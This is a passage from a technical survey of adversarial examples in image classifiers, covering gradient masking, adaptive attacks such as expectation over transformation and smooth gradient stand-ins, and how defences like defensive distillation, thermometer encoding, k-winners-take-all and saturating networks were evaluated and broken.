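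*Stochastic gradients* depend on random choices that the defence makes while classifying, so a gradient computed for one draw can be misleading for the next. One defence randomly resized each image and padded it with a random border. Its designers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8% on images the network had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), and reduced accuracy to 0%.

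*Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long computations, in which the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large by the time it reaches the image. PixelDefend, for example, uses an image-generating model to move each image towards a more probable one before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%.

They got past PixelDefend and the shattering defences by using a smooth function that approximates the masked step. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the network's output, and a backward pass, which combines the derivatives of all the steps from the output back to the image. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass and substitutes the smooth function only in the backward pass. A quantiser's output is nearly equal to its input, so the identity function, whose derivative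 is 1, can replace it. In the example above, every entry of the gradient then becomes 1/100, and a single sign step of 0.06 against the gradient flips the class.

Keeping the real defence in the forward pass matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. Even with the real defence in the forward pass, the attack tends to need more steps than usual because each substituted gradient is slightly wrong.

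A stand-in for the masked part can only work if it resembles that part over distances about as long as the attack's steps. If the identity function works as the stand-in, the masked part is probably close to linear at that scale, but the network behind it can still be strongly curved.

### From defensive distillation to the 2018 survey

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, from *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The defender trains a network whose class scores are divided by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. These probabilities then serve as labels for training a second network of the same design at the same temperature. The defender sets T back to 1 before deploying the second network. The idea was that attacks exploit large gradients, so a smoother network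 with smaller gradients should be harder to attack.

In the first tests of defensive distillation on handwritten digits, the success rate of an attack that completely changes a few pixels fell from about 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then tested FGSM with ε = 0.3 in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. It succeeded on 88.03% of digits against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against a network distilled at T = 100.

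Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times as large. In their experiment, the combined size of the ten class scores rose from an average of 5.8 to 482. Once the defender stops dividing by 100, the softmax saturates and the gradient of the probabilities vanishes, much as it did for the ballot classifiers. The few-pixel attack used the gradient of the scores, but it failed because it gave weight to score changes that no longer affected the probabilities.

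Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 again before computing the gradient. With this and two other small changes, the few-pixel attack made the distilled network assign a chosen wrong class to 96.4% of the digits, compared with 86% for an undistilled network. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which is highest, so this step did not change the classifier's decisions. Their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presented three stronger attacks that succeeded every time on both kinds of network.

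Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed but did not prove robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, among them thermometer encoding, an input code intended to break linearity. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

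One of the broken defences, which randomly switches off units in the network, shows that a failed one-step attack can be poor evidence of robustness. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step, but an attack that took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each one reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

### Diagnostic signs

Athalye and colleagues also list five results that should make a researcher suspect masking, because a properly working attack would not produce any of them.

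| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The many-step attack could have reached the same point |
| An attack without access to the gradient beats one that uses it | The attacker with the gradient has all the other attacker's information and more |
| An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images | The attacker could turn any image into plain grey |
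| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | Every change within the smaller budget is still allowed |

Attacks without gradient access include those that search using only the model's answers and those that transfer examples from another model.

The quantised classifier shows several of these signs, but not all of them. PGD fails on it at any budget, while an attacker who only compares scores succeeds. But FGSM does no better than PGD, since neither moves the image. Random sampling within a budget of 0.06 would almost never find an adversarial example, because the mean of 100 random changes would have to be about 14 standard deviations from zero.

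Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, applied an extended version of the list to networks trained to protect the privacy of their training data. This training limits each image's influence on the weights and adds noise to the updates. Other researchers had reported that some settings also made networks more robust. For one network design with strong noise and a high limit, Boenisch and colleagues found that PGD's success rate stopped rising after about 10 steps and never reached 100%, whereas it did reach 100% in other settings. They attribute this to unintended masking. Their overall results suggest that private training makes networks less robust.

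The signs can reveal masking, but their absence doesn't rule it out. Most of them compare one attack with another, so if masking weakens every attack in the comparison, the ranking can look normal. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but many researchers came to treat the list as a sufficient test.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights and learns the noise's strength during training. Its inventors had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a convolutional network on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked it at ε = 4/255. In the columns marked "averaged", the attack used the mean of 25 gradients at each step.

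| Network | No attack | FGSM | FGSM, averaged | PGD | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.1% | 61.7% | | 50.9% | |
| With noise | 82.0% | 71.2% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise seems to add almost 10 points of robust accuracy against ordinary PGD, but the noisy network does more than 6 points worse than the network without noise against averaged PGD. Popovic and colleagues found a smaller reversal of the same kind in a vision transformer. Both networks also had adversarial training, so masking explains the gain from the noise but not all of their robustness. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but caution that even this may miss some cases.

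Gradient-free attacks can also be too weak to expose masking. Gomes tested two published CIFAR-10 defences, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, with SPSA, which estimates a slope from the model's outputs at nearby points. At ε = 8/255, the defences kept 67% and 73% accuracy, about the same as against PGD. AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, reduced accuracy to 39% for both.

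Researchers still use the checklist as if it could prove robustness. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) presents a malware detector that reduces the precision of its inputs. Attacks with and without gradients had similarly low success rates, and the paper infers "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". But we would also expect similar rates if none of the attacks suited the defence.

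### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that seemed unlikely to rely on masking. The defence feeds the network several copies of an image at once, at resolutions from 32 pixels a side down to 4, each with random noise, shifts and colour changes. The small involuntary movements of the human eye inspired this approach. The defence also reads a prediction from many of the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the intermediate layers mostly still respond as they would to a dog.

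A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from all of that class's scores. For each class, it returns a score near the top across the layers but not the highest (the third-highest in the released code), so a single badly fooled layer cannot determine the outcome.

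Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. They used no adversarial training. Gradient attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class. This often happens with robust networks, and it suggested that an attacker could follow the gradient successfully.

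Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its public code and found severe gradient masking. On a two-dimensional slice through the space of images, the loss had tall spikes and many local optima where a gradient attack could get stuck. Using the same random choices for every point made the loss surface much smoother. Averaging over many random choices also smoothed it on a large scale, though small spikes remained.

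They also tested the original attack after retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs on 100 test images, and each row after the first PGD row adds to the attack in the row above it.

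| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made on a copy that replaces CrossMax with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest single drop came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while making the adversarial examples. The average is a smooth stand-in for CrossMax, and the resulting examples still fool the real defence.

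An earlier version of the attackers' evaluation, which reported that the defence had almost no robustness, contained an error. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that their code ran up to 20 rounds of PGD and let each round change the image by up to 8/255 from the previous round's output, so the total change could reach a plainly visible 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version. To prevent such errors, they now recommend saving the finished adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program.

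Fort also measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defence that used all 54 layers, and described the figure as preliminary. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models because they were not public, so the two results don't contradict each other. Each accuracy figure is only an upper limit on its model's true robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

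Fort also objects that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed two altered images and asked the audience to pick from a short list of classes. They mostly agreed with the network that a house was a road and the sea was a mountain. An image whose true class has changed is not an adversarial example. But two images are little evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes were interpretable. They conclude that interpretable gradients do not reliably indicate robustness.

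### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Some defences suspected of masking their gradients turn out not to. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One compression model, Hyperprior, stayed accurate under attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under gradient-free attacks and attacks that used smooth stand-ins. Another, CRDR, stayed accurate under all of them, and PGD with the true gradient was the strongest or nearly the strongest attack on it, as one would expect of a model with useful gradients. With a budget of 16/255, however, a stand-in sometimes worked better than the true gradient, so even CRDR may mask its gradients over longer distances.

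The attacker's software can also cause masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. The usual tools computed incorrect gradients through those steps, and researchers have since released a corrected version. The review still found no test procedure that works for every kind of system.

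Finding the right attack for a defence takes skill, and a generic attempt often fails. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break defences. Using models available in March 2025, the agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones.

Privacy research has run into the same problem. Model inversion attacks reconstruct training images from a trained network, and some defences change the gradients these attacks follow. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that simple adaptations of the attacks recover substantially more private information than standard tests had suggested.

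### Consequences for claim 3

A network that withstands FGSM but not some other attack shows that one gradient-sign step does not always work. The network still has adversarial examples, since the other attack found them.

Such counterexamples also occur without a defence. Gomes trained two ordinary convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one for 20 epochs (passes through the training images) and the other for 100. At ε = 8/255, the first had 3% accuracy under FGSM and the second had 43%, but both fell to 0% under PGD. Longer training made the one-step attack much less effective but gave no protection against PGD. Stronger curvature or a saturated loss could be the cause, but we can't tell which from these figures.

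A network with a masked gradient may still be nearly linear at a coarser scale than the gradient measures. An attacker can test this by taking a single step in a direction found without using the masked gradient. Papernot and co-authors did so for defensive distillation. They trained a substitute network to imitate the distilled network's answers, then used FGSM examples made for the substitute against the distilled network. These succeeded at every temperature they tried, although FGSM on the distilled network had failed. In the experiment by Popovic and colleagues, one step along an averaged gradient reduced the noisy network's accuracy to 60.6%, about the same as ordinary FGSM achieved on the network without noise. Both networks were still vulnerable to a one-step attack, as the quantised classifier is. Claim 3 predicts this for a network that is nearly linear at the scale of the attack,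 though a successful step doesn't prove near-linearity.

The evidence from Ensemble Everything Everywhere is less clear. Averaging made its loss smooth on a large scale, but a smooth loss can still curve, and the strongest attack took hundreds of steps. A more direct test would be to take a single step along the averaged gradient and compute r, the ratio of the actual to the predicted drop in the average margin.

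## Models and defences designed to be nonlinear

Researchers can test claim 5, that sufficiently nonlinear models resist attack, by building such models and attacking them. The attack has to suit the model, because a nonlinear model that withstands FGSM may only be masking its gradient.

It also matters where in the model the nonlinearity sits. The dot-product argument behind claim 1 adds up thousands of small effects, one for each pixel, and it depends more on the adding than on the straight lines. Suppose a score is a sum of separate curves, one for each pixel:

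$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i)$$

When a classifier's score is the sum of one curve per pixel, an attacker can move each pixel to the point within ε of its original value where its curve is lowest. The small drops add up as they do in a linear classifier. Making each pixel's contribution nonlinear therefore doesn't remove the weakness unless the curves are nearly flat around the original pixel values.

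### Radial basis function networks

Goodfellow and colleagues offered the radial basis function (RBF) network as their example of a nonlinear model that resists. In its simplest form, the output for one class is

$$p(x) = \exp\big(-\beta\,\lVert x-\mu \rVert_2^2\big)$$

where μ is a stored centre and β sets how quickly the response fades with distance. The output is close to 1 only near the centre, whereas a linear score keeps growing the further an image moves in the right direction.

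Goodfellow et al. attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST using FGSM with ε = 0.25. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, compared with 99.9% for a softmax classifier. Its average confidence was 60.6% on unaltered digits and 1.2% on the altered digits it misclassified. Goodfellow et al. call RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that the networks have low confidence when fooled, but in their closing summary they list RBF networks as resistant without that qualification.

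A network can lose confidence under an attack without resisting it. Robust accuracy measures only whether answers are correct, and by that measure a network that gets more than half the digits wrong has not resisted. Low confidence helps only if the system may decline to answer. The average confidence on mistakes was 1.2%, so at least 96% of them must have had a confidence below 30%. A system that declined to answer below that threshold would have caught those mistakes, but it would probably also have rejected some unaltered digits that the network got right.

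The RBF network also had low confidence on inputs that are not digits. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to several classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5. A maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images and softmax regression on 59.8%, but the RBF network never did.

FGSM may not be the best attack on this kind of defence. It is designed to raise the loss, and it can do that by moving the image away from the correct centre without moving it close to another. An attacker who wanted a confident mistake would move the image towards a wrong centre. The 1.2% figure therefore covers only the mistakes that FGSM caused, and other attacks within the same budget might cause more confident ones.

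The lower error rate may not come from nonlinearity either. To choose between two classes with the same β, the network compares the image's squared distances to the two centres:

$$\lVert x-\mu_2 \rVert_2^2 - \lVert x-\mu_1 \rVert_2^2 = 2\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top x + \text{constant}$$

The squared terms in x cancel, so the boundary between the classes is exactly linear and the curvature affects only the confidence. If the centres are the class averages, this is the nearest-centroid classifier that Tanay and Griffin used as their reference, whose boundary is not tilted. The network could then beat softmax regression because its boundary is further from the data. This is only a possible explanation, because the formula in the 2014 paper also allows a different β for each class, which would curve the boundaries.

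RBF units sacrifice recall for precision, according to Goodfellow and colleagues. A linear unit responds to every input far enough in one direction, so it recognises many variations of a pattern but also responds strongly to unfamiliar inputs. An RBF unit responds only near one point, so it misses a pattern that has changed significantly. To overcome this limitation, the researchers tried deeper models built from quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, but every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist attack had a high error even on its training images. They hoped that better optimisation methods would eventually make such models trainable.

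Such methods now exist for small networks with polynomial activations. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) turns training into a convex problem, which has no poor local optima. On the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, a standard polynomial network had 99.3% accuracy on unaltered inputs and 15.0% under a max-norm attack of size 0.9. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76.4% without lowering accuracy on unaltered inputs. On a dataset of radar measurements, standard training gave 83.1% without an attack and 52.1% under an attack of size 0.25, while adversarial training gave 80.3% and 64.8%. Both datasets are small tables of measurements rather than images, and the attack size for the breast cancer data is large. Still, the standard and adversarially trained networks both had polynomial activations, so the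 difference in robustness came from the training objective.

### Saturating networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, started from the linear explanation. They note that active processes in a real nerve cell's branches limit linear summation to roughly 10 to 100 inputs, rather than thousands, and make much of the cell behave like a switch. They tried to give artificial networks similar switch-like behaviour.

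Their method adds a penalty to the training loss for every unit that is not on a flat stretch of its activation function. When all the units are on flat stretches, or saturated, a small change to the image should hardly change the output. A ReLU is flat below zero, so the penalty is the unit's input whenever that is positive. For a sigmoid, they penalised the slope. They increased the weight of the penalty gradually during training, because the networks did not train well otherwise.

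In the first results, on MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM reduced the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network to 5.62%, while a saturated network kept 98.45% and a network adversarially trained with FGSM kept 83.83%. All three had about 99.3% accuracy on unaltered digits.

Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger attacks on fully connected networks. They used gradient descent to push an image towards a chosen wrong class, and in some cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, the saturated network resisted the attack for 30 million steps. L-BFGS, the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used, failed on most pairs of classes after 1,000 steps, though it usually fooled an ordinary network in one or two steps. They attributed this resistance to the saturated network's output, which is flat over long distances and changes only in sharp transitions.

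Neither search limited the size of the perturbation, so these failures suggested gradient masking. A year later, Athalye and colleagues listed failure without such a limit among the signs of masking.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, found the reason within weeks by training their own saturated networks and examining the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. On the remaining images, it succeeded 62% of the time.

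The cause is limited floating-point precision, as it was for the paper-ballot classifiers. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid unit with an input of 18 outputs exactly 1, so the usual formula for its slope, output × (1 − output), gives zero. Halving the input to 9 lowers the output only to 0.9999, but the computed slope is then about 0.0001, and its sign is usable.

Brendel and Bethge's attack did essentially this. They made a copy of the network and reduced the gain of its sigmoids (the factor that multiplies each unit's input). They computed the gradient on this copy, took a single FGSM step and fed the result to the original network. In the ReLU network the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the final layer instead. The table gives the accuracies.

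| Network | No attack | FGSM | FGSM with a stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

These networks had almost no robustness to begin with, so the failure was in how it was measured. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, and they say they cannot be certain the same attack would work on Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks. Their result also supports claim 3, even though the networks were trained specifically to leave the linear regime. One gradient-sign step was enough to fool them when the attacker computed it on a slightly softer copy.

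Nayebi and Ganguli proposed a second, purely linear source of robustness. The weights of saturated networks are heavy-tailed, with most near zero and a few very large. For a given 2-norm, such weights have a smaller sum of absolute values, so a max-norm attack can change the output less. In a linear example with two random class prototypes, heavy-tailed weights raised the perturbation size needed to cause a mistake by almost 40%, relative to the typical size of an input value, and weights drawn from a saturated network raised it by up to 300%.

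The direction of this effect agrees with claim 1, but the example is favourable because its test input is one of the prototypes, so every input value supports the correct class. Even with normally distributed weights, their formula gives a necessary change of about 1.1 times the average input value, which is clearly perceptible.

### Thermometer encoding

The linear explanation also motivated thermometer encoding, a defence that Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow proposed in 2018 to make a network's response to each pixel nonlinear. The encoding replaces a pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, each recording whether the value exceeds a threshold. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

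An ordinary first layer multiplies a pixel value by one weight, so equal changes in brightness have equal effects. After thermometer encoding, each threshold has its own weight, so the response to the pixel can be any step function. But if training gives neighbouring thresholds similar weights, the steps have similar heights and the function approximates a straight line.

The staircases still feed into a sum over all pixels. With ten levels and a budget of 0.031, about three fifths of evenly spread pixel values lie close enough to a threshold to cross it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the attacker could push well over a thousand of them across a threshold, each changing the sum slightly.

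A staircase has no useful derivative, so the defence's designers built an attack that searches over the encoded values. They used it to test the defence and to train networks adversarially. One of their tests showed a sign of gradient masking, because examples transferred from another adversarially trained network reduced their best network's accuracy to 67%, while their attack with full access to the network reduced it only to 80%.

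Athalye and colleagues used a ramp as a smooth approximation of each step of the staircase. On a network trained without adversarial training, this attack reduced accuracy to 1% at ε = 0.015. The designers had reported 50% accuracy at twice that ε. Athalye and colleagues found no measurable improvement over a standard network.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) knew of these attacks and, in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, tried to make the gradient impossible to approximate. They describe their goal as a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated", which amounts to deliberate gradient masking.

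They replaced the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer unchanged and sets the others to zero. Suppose that k is 2 and a layer produces the values 3.00, 2.00 and 1.99. The function keeps 3.00 and 2.00 and sets 1.99 to zero. If a tiny change to the image raises the last value to 2.01, the function keeps that value and sets 2.00 to zero instead. The two values reach the next layer through different weights, so the output jumps.

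The linear pieces of a k-winners-take-all network don't join at their edges as those of a ReLU network do. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a layer with random weights, the change to the input needed to alter the set of winners shrinks as the layer gets wider. Training still works because a small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few training images at a time, and the loss averages over all the images.

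They tested the function in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, keeping the largest 10% of each layer's values. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a ReLU network had 0% accuracy under attack and a k-winners-take-all network had 13.1%. Adversarial training raised these figures to 43.6% and 50.7%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, adversarial training gave 42.7% and 56.9% under a slightly larger perturbation budget. They argued that attacking through a smooth approximation would not work, because it would have to replace the function in every layer and the errors would accumulate.

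Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined this defence and twelve others. They ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as they reported for the original evaluation, but it did not reliably increase the loss and seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction. Even when no pixel changed by more than 0.1%, the margin stayed nearly constant for a short distance, jumped to another level, and jumped again. The gradient gave the slope between jumps but no information about the jumps themselves.

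At each step, their attack estimated the average slope around the current image from 20,000 random perturbations, so it did not need a stand-in for the function. The perturbations had a typical size per pixel equal to the budget of 8/255. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The loss is therefore extremely jagged over very short distances but has a useful slope when averaged over distances about as large as the budget. Because the attack took many steps, its success doesn't show that this averaged loss is close to linear.

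Tramèr and colleagues also suggest that the jumps may create adversarial examples. Where a smoother network would be confidently right, large fluctuations in the scores can give a wrong class the highest score at some points. Strong nonlinearity would then be a cause of vulnerability, which claim 5 does not allow for.

### When the defence weakens adversarial training

Thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all both seemed to work best when combined with adversarial training. The table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracies their designers reported with those under attacks adapted to each defence, all with a budget of about 0.031.

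| Network | First reported | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarially trained | 80% | 30% |
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50.7% | 0.16% |

In tests by Athalye and colleagues, an adversarially trained network with neither component kept 47% accuracy under attack, so both defences made adversarial training less effective. Adversarial training needs an attack that finds the network's current weaknesses. That attack relies on the gradient, so it fails when a component makes the gradient uninformative. The network then learns to withstand changes that do little damage.

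The two training methods therefore failed for different reasons. The networks without adversarial training were no more robust than standard ones, and the original tests had mismeasured their robustness. The adversarially trained networks were less robust than ordinary networks given the same training, so they had also lost real robustness.

### Associative memories

The classifier in Krotov and Hopfield (2017), *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, applies its nonlinearity after summing over pixels. It holds 2,000 learned patterns. For each pattern, it computes a weighted sum of the pixels and, if the sum is positive, raises it to the power n. It then adds up the patterns' votes for each class, weighted by these powers.

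The power n determines how many patterns affect a decision. If the sums for two patterns are 10 and 9, the second has 81% of the first one's influence when n is 2 but only 4% when n is 30. With a small n, the network combines many patterns, and each comes to represent a feature that several digits share. The decision depends almost entirely on the best match when n is large, and most patterns come to look like whole digits. Error on unaltered MNIST digits stayed between 1.4% and 1.8% for powers from 2 to 30.

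Krotov and Hopfield made adversarial images by changing a digit along the gradient until the network gave its top two classes equal scores. For n = 2 and n = 3, the result looked like the original digit with a little speckled noise. For n = 30, it looked like a blend of two digits, or like the original with a faint second digit behind it. A person would also find the n = 30 images ambiguous, so that network's decision boundary seems to lie closer to where people would put it.

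They then moved each image one step past the boundary and tested it on the other networks. The network with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the images that fooled the networks with n = 2 and n = 3. But each network misclassified about 99% of the images made for it, because those images were constructed to cross its boundary. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) also notes that networks with high powers resisted images transferred from networks with lower powers, but not images made for them.

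The evidence for robustness is therefore the appearance of the images and their failure to transfer. Krotov and Hopfield did not report robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the other defences. Failure to transfer is weak evidence, since Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, because two networks can differ greatly internally. The appearance of the images is stronger evidence because they come from an attack on the network itself, but a different attack might have found smaller and less meaningful changes.

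It is also unclear whether the robustness comes from the high power. Such a memory is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer whose activation function is a steep polynomial. Krotov and Hopfield tried replacing the ReLUs in ordinary deep networks with steep polynomials. The networks became somewhat more robust but did worse than the associative memories, and Krotov and Hopfield concluded that other parts of their training method also matter. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) similarly warns against extending the result to any network with high-degree activations.

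*Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks* (2026) gives more reason for caution, although it tests reconstruction rather than classification. It measures how well several memories reconstruct stored photographs from attacked copies. With 50 stored images, modern Hopfield networks, which are strongly nonlinear and belong to the same family as Krotov and Hopfield's models, were less robust to PGD than the convolutional design that the paper proposes. Their mean squared error was roughly 0.12, compared with 0.02 for the convolutional design.

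### Trees, nearest neighbours and newer architectures

Some classifiers have no useful gradient even though they weren't designed as defences. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.5, and each sequence of results leads to a leaf that assigns a class. The output is constant within each leaf's range of inputs and jumps at the edges.

An attacker can fool a tree without a gradient by reading its thresholds directly. To reach a particular leaf, the attacker must move each pixel on the path to the required side of its threshold, so the budget needed is the largest single move. Suppose an image has pixel values of 0.55 and 0.30, and a leaf of the wrong class requires the first to be below 0.50 and the second above 0.32. A budget just over 0.05 is enough. Checking every wrong-class leaf gives the exact smallest budget for a single tree. If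 an important pixel lies near its threshold, the tree is easy to fool however nonlinear it is.

A nearest-neighbour classifier can be fooled with even simpler geometry. Let a be the stored image closest to x, and b a stored image of another class. As with the RBF network, the squared terms cancel when the classifier compares the distances, so the boundary between a and b is flat. A max-norm attack can make b closer than a exactly when

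$$2\epsilon\,\lVert b-a \rVert_1 \;>\; \lVert x-b \rVert_2^2 - \lVert x-a \rVert_2^2$$

The left side adds up a small contribution from every pixel, as in the dot-product argument. Other stored images of the correct class may still be closer to the input than b, so the attacker may have to try several targets. The gradient is masked, but the underlying comparison is linear, which explains how Papernot and co-authors could fool such a classifier with examples made for a smoothed version of it.

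Similar reasoning applies to two architectures that have attracted interest more recently. In a spiking network, each unit accumulates input and emits a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The pulse has no useful derivative, so training commonly replaces it with a smooth curve when computing gradients. An attacker can use the same curve to compute gradients for an attack.

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network replaces each weight with a learned curve of one variable, so each unit in its first layer computes a sum of curves, one for each pixel. An attacker who can change every pixel by a small amount ε can shift that sum by about ε times the total of the curves' absolute slopes. Such a network may be robust if training makes the curves flat around typical pixel values, but curved connections alone are no reason to expect robustness. These are inferences from the designs, and measuring robustness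 requires strong attacks on trained networks.

### Nonlinearity at the scale of the attack

No one has shown that nonlinearity alone lets any of these models keep high robust accuracy at a stated budget against an attack adapted to it. The k-winners-take-all network is the clearest counterexample to a literal reading of claim 5, because it is far from linear by any measure that uses its gradient, yet its accuracy fell to zero under attack.

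One could reasonably reply that the network was not nonlinear in the right way, but claim 5 becomes untestable if every broken model is judged afterwards not to have been nonlinear enough. To be testable, the claim must specify the distance over which the model must be nonlinear and what its output should look like there.

How well rounding protects a classifier depends on how far a pixel must move before its rounded value changes. Rounding pixels to the nearest 0.01 hardly protected the linear classifier from an attack of 0.06. But if every pixel of an image is exactly 0 or 1, and the classifier first rounds each pixel to the closer of the two, no change smaller than 0.5 per pixel can affect its answer. Both kinds of rounding make the gradient zero, which hides adversarial examples from attacks that rely on it, but only the coarse rounding removes the ones smaller than 0.5 per pixel.

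This proves that a strongly nonlinear classifier can be robust, at least on idealised black-and-white images. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, except for the grey pixels at the edges of their strokes, which an attacker could still push across the threshold. Photographs consist mostly of intermediate values, so thresholding would do little to protect them.

The classifier with coarse rounding is robust because its output is constant across the whole perturbation budget. It is therefore linear near the image, with a slope of zero, and the nonlinearity that protects it lies outside that budget. The k-winners-take-all network instead has dense jumps close to every image.

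Repeated failures of published defences do not rule out a robust nonlinear model for photographs. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack breaks a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. But a successful attack shows only that one trained network is vulnerable, not that every network using the same idea is. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined, but they explicitly do not claim that the underlying techniques have no merit, and accept that some versions may improve robustness.

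The failures are also not independent evidence about nonlinearity. Saturation, thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all all interfered with the gradient, and researchers first tested them with attacks that rely on it. Testing defences this way favours designs that hide adversarial examples, because they get the best early results. A model whose output was flat around photographs and changed only between classes would be a better test of claim 5, but Goodfellow and colleagues could not train their most nonlinear candidates well enough to run that test.

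## How training against one-step attacks destroys the linear approximation

FGSM training lowers a network's loss at one altered copy of each image, the copy with the highest loss under the linear approximation. That loss can fall because the network has become robust, or because the loss surface has bent so that the approximation now leads to a harmless point. One-step adversarial training therefore tests claims 2 and 3, since it can remove local linearity and still leave the network vulnerable.

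### FGSM training on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the first version of this experiment on a maxout network that classified MNIST digits. FGSM training cut the network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence when it made a mistake was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, so the direction of the perturbation mattered.

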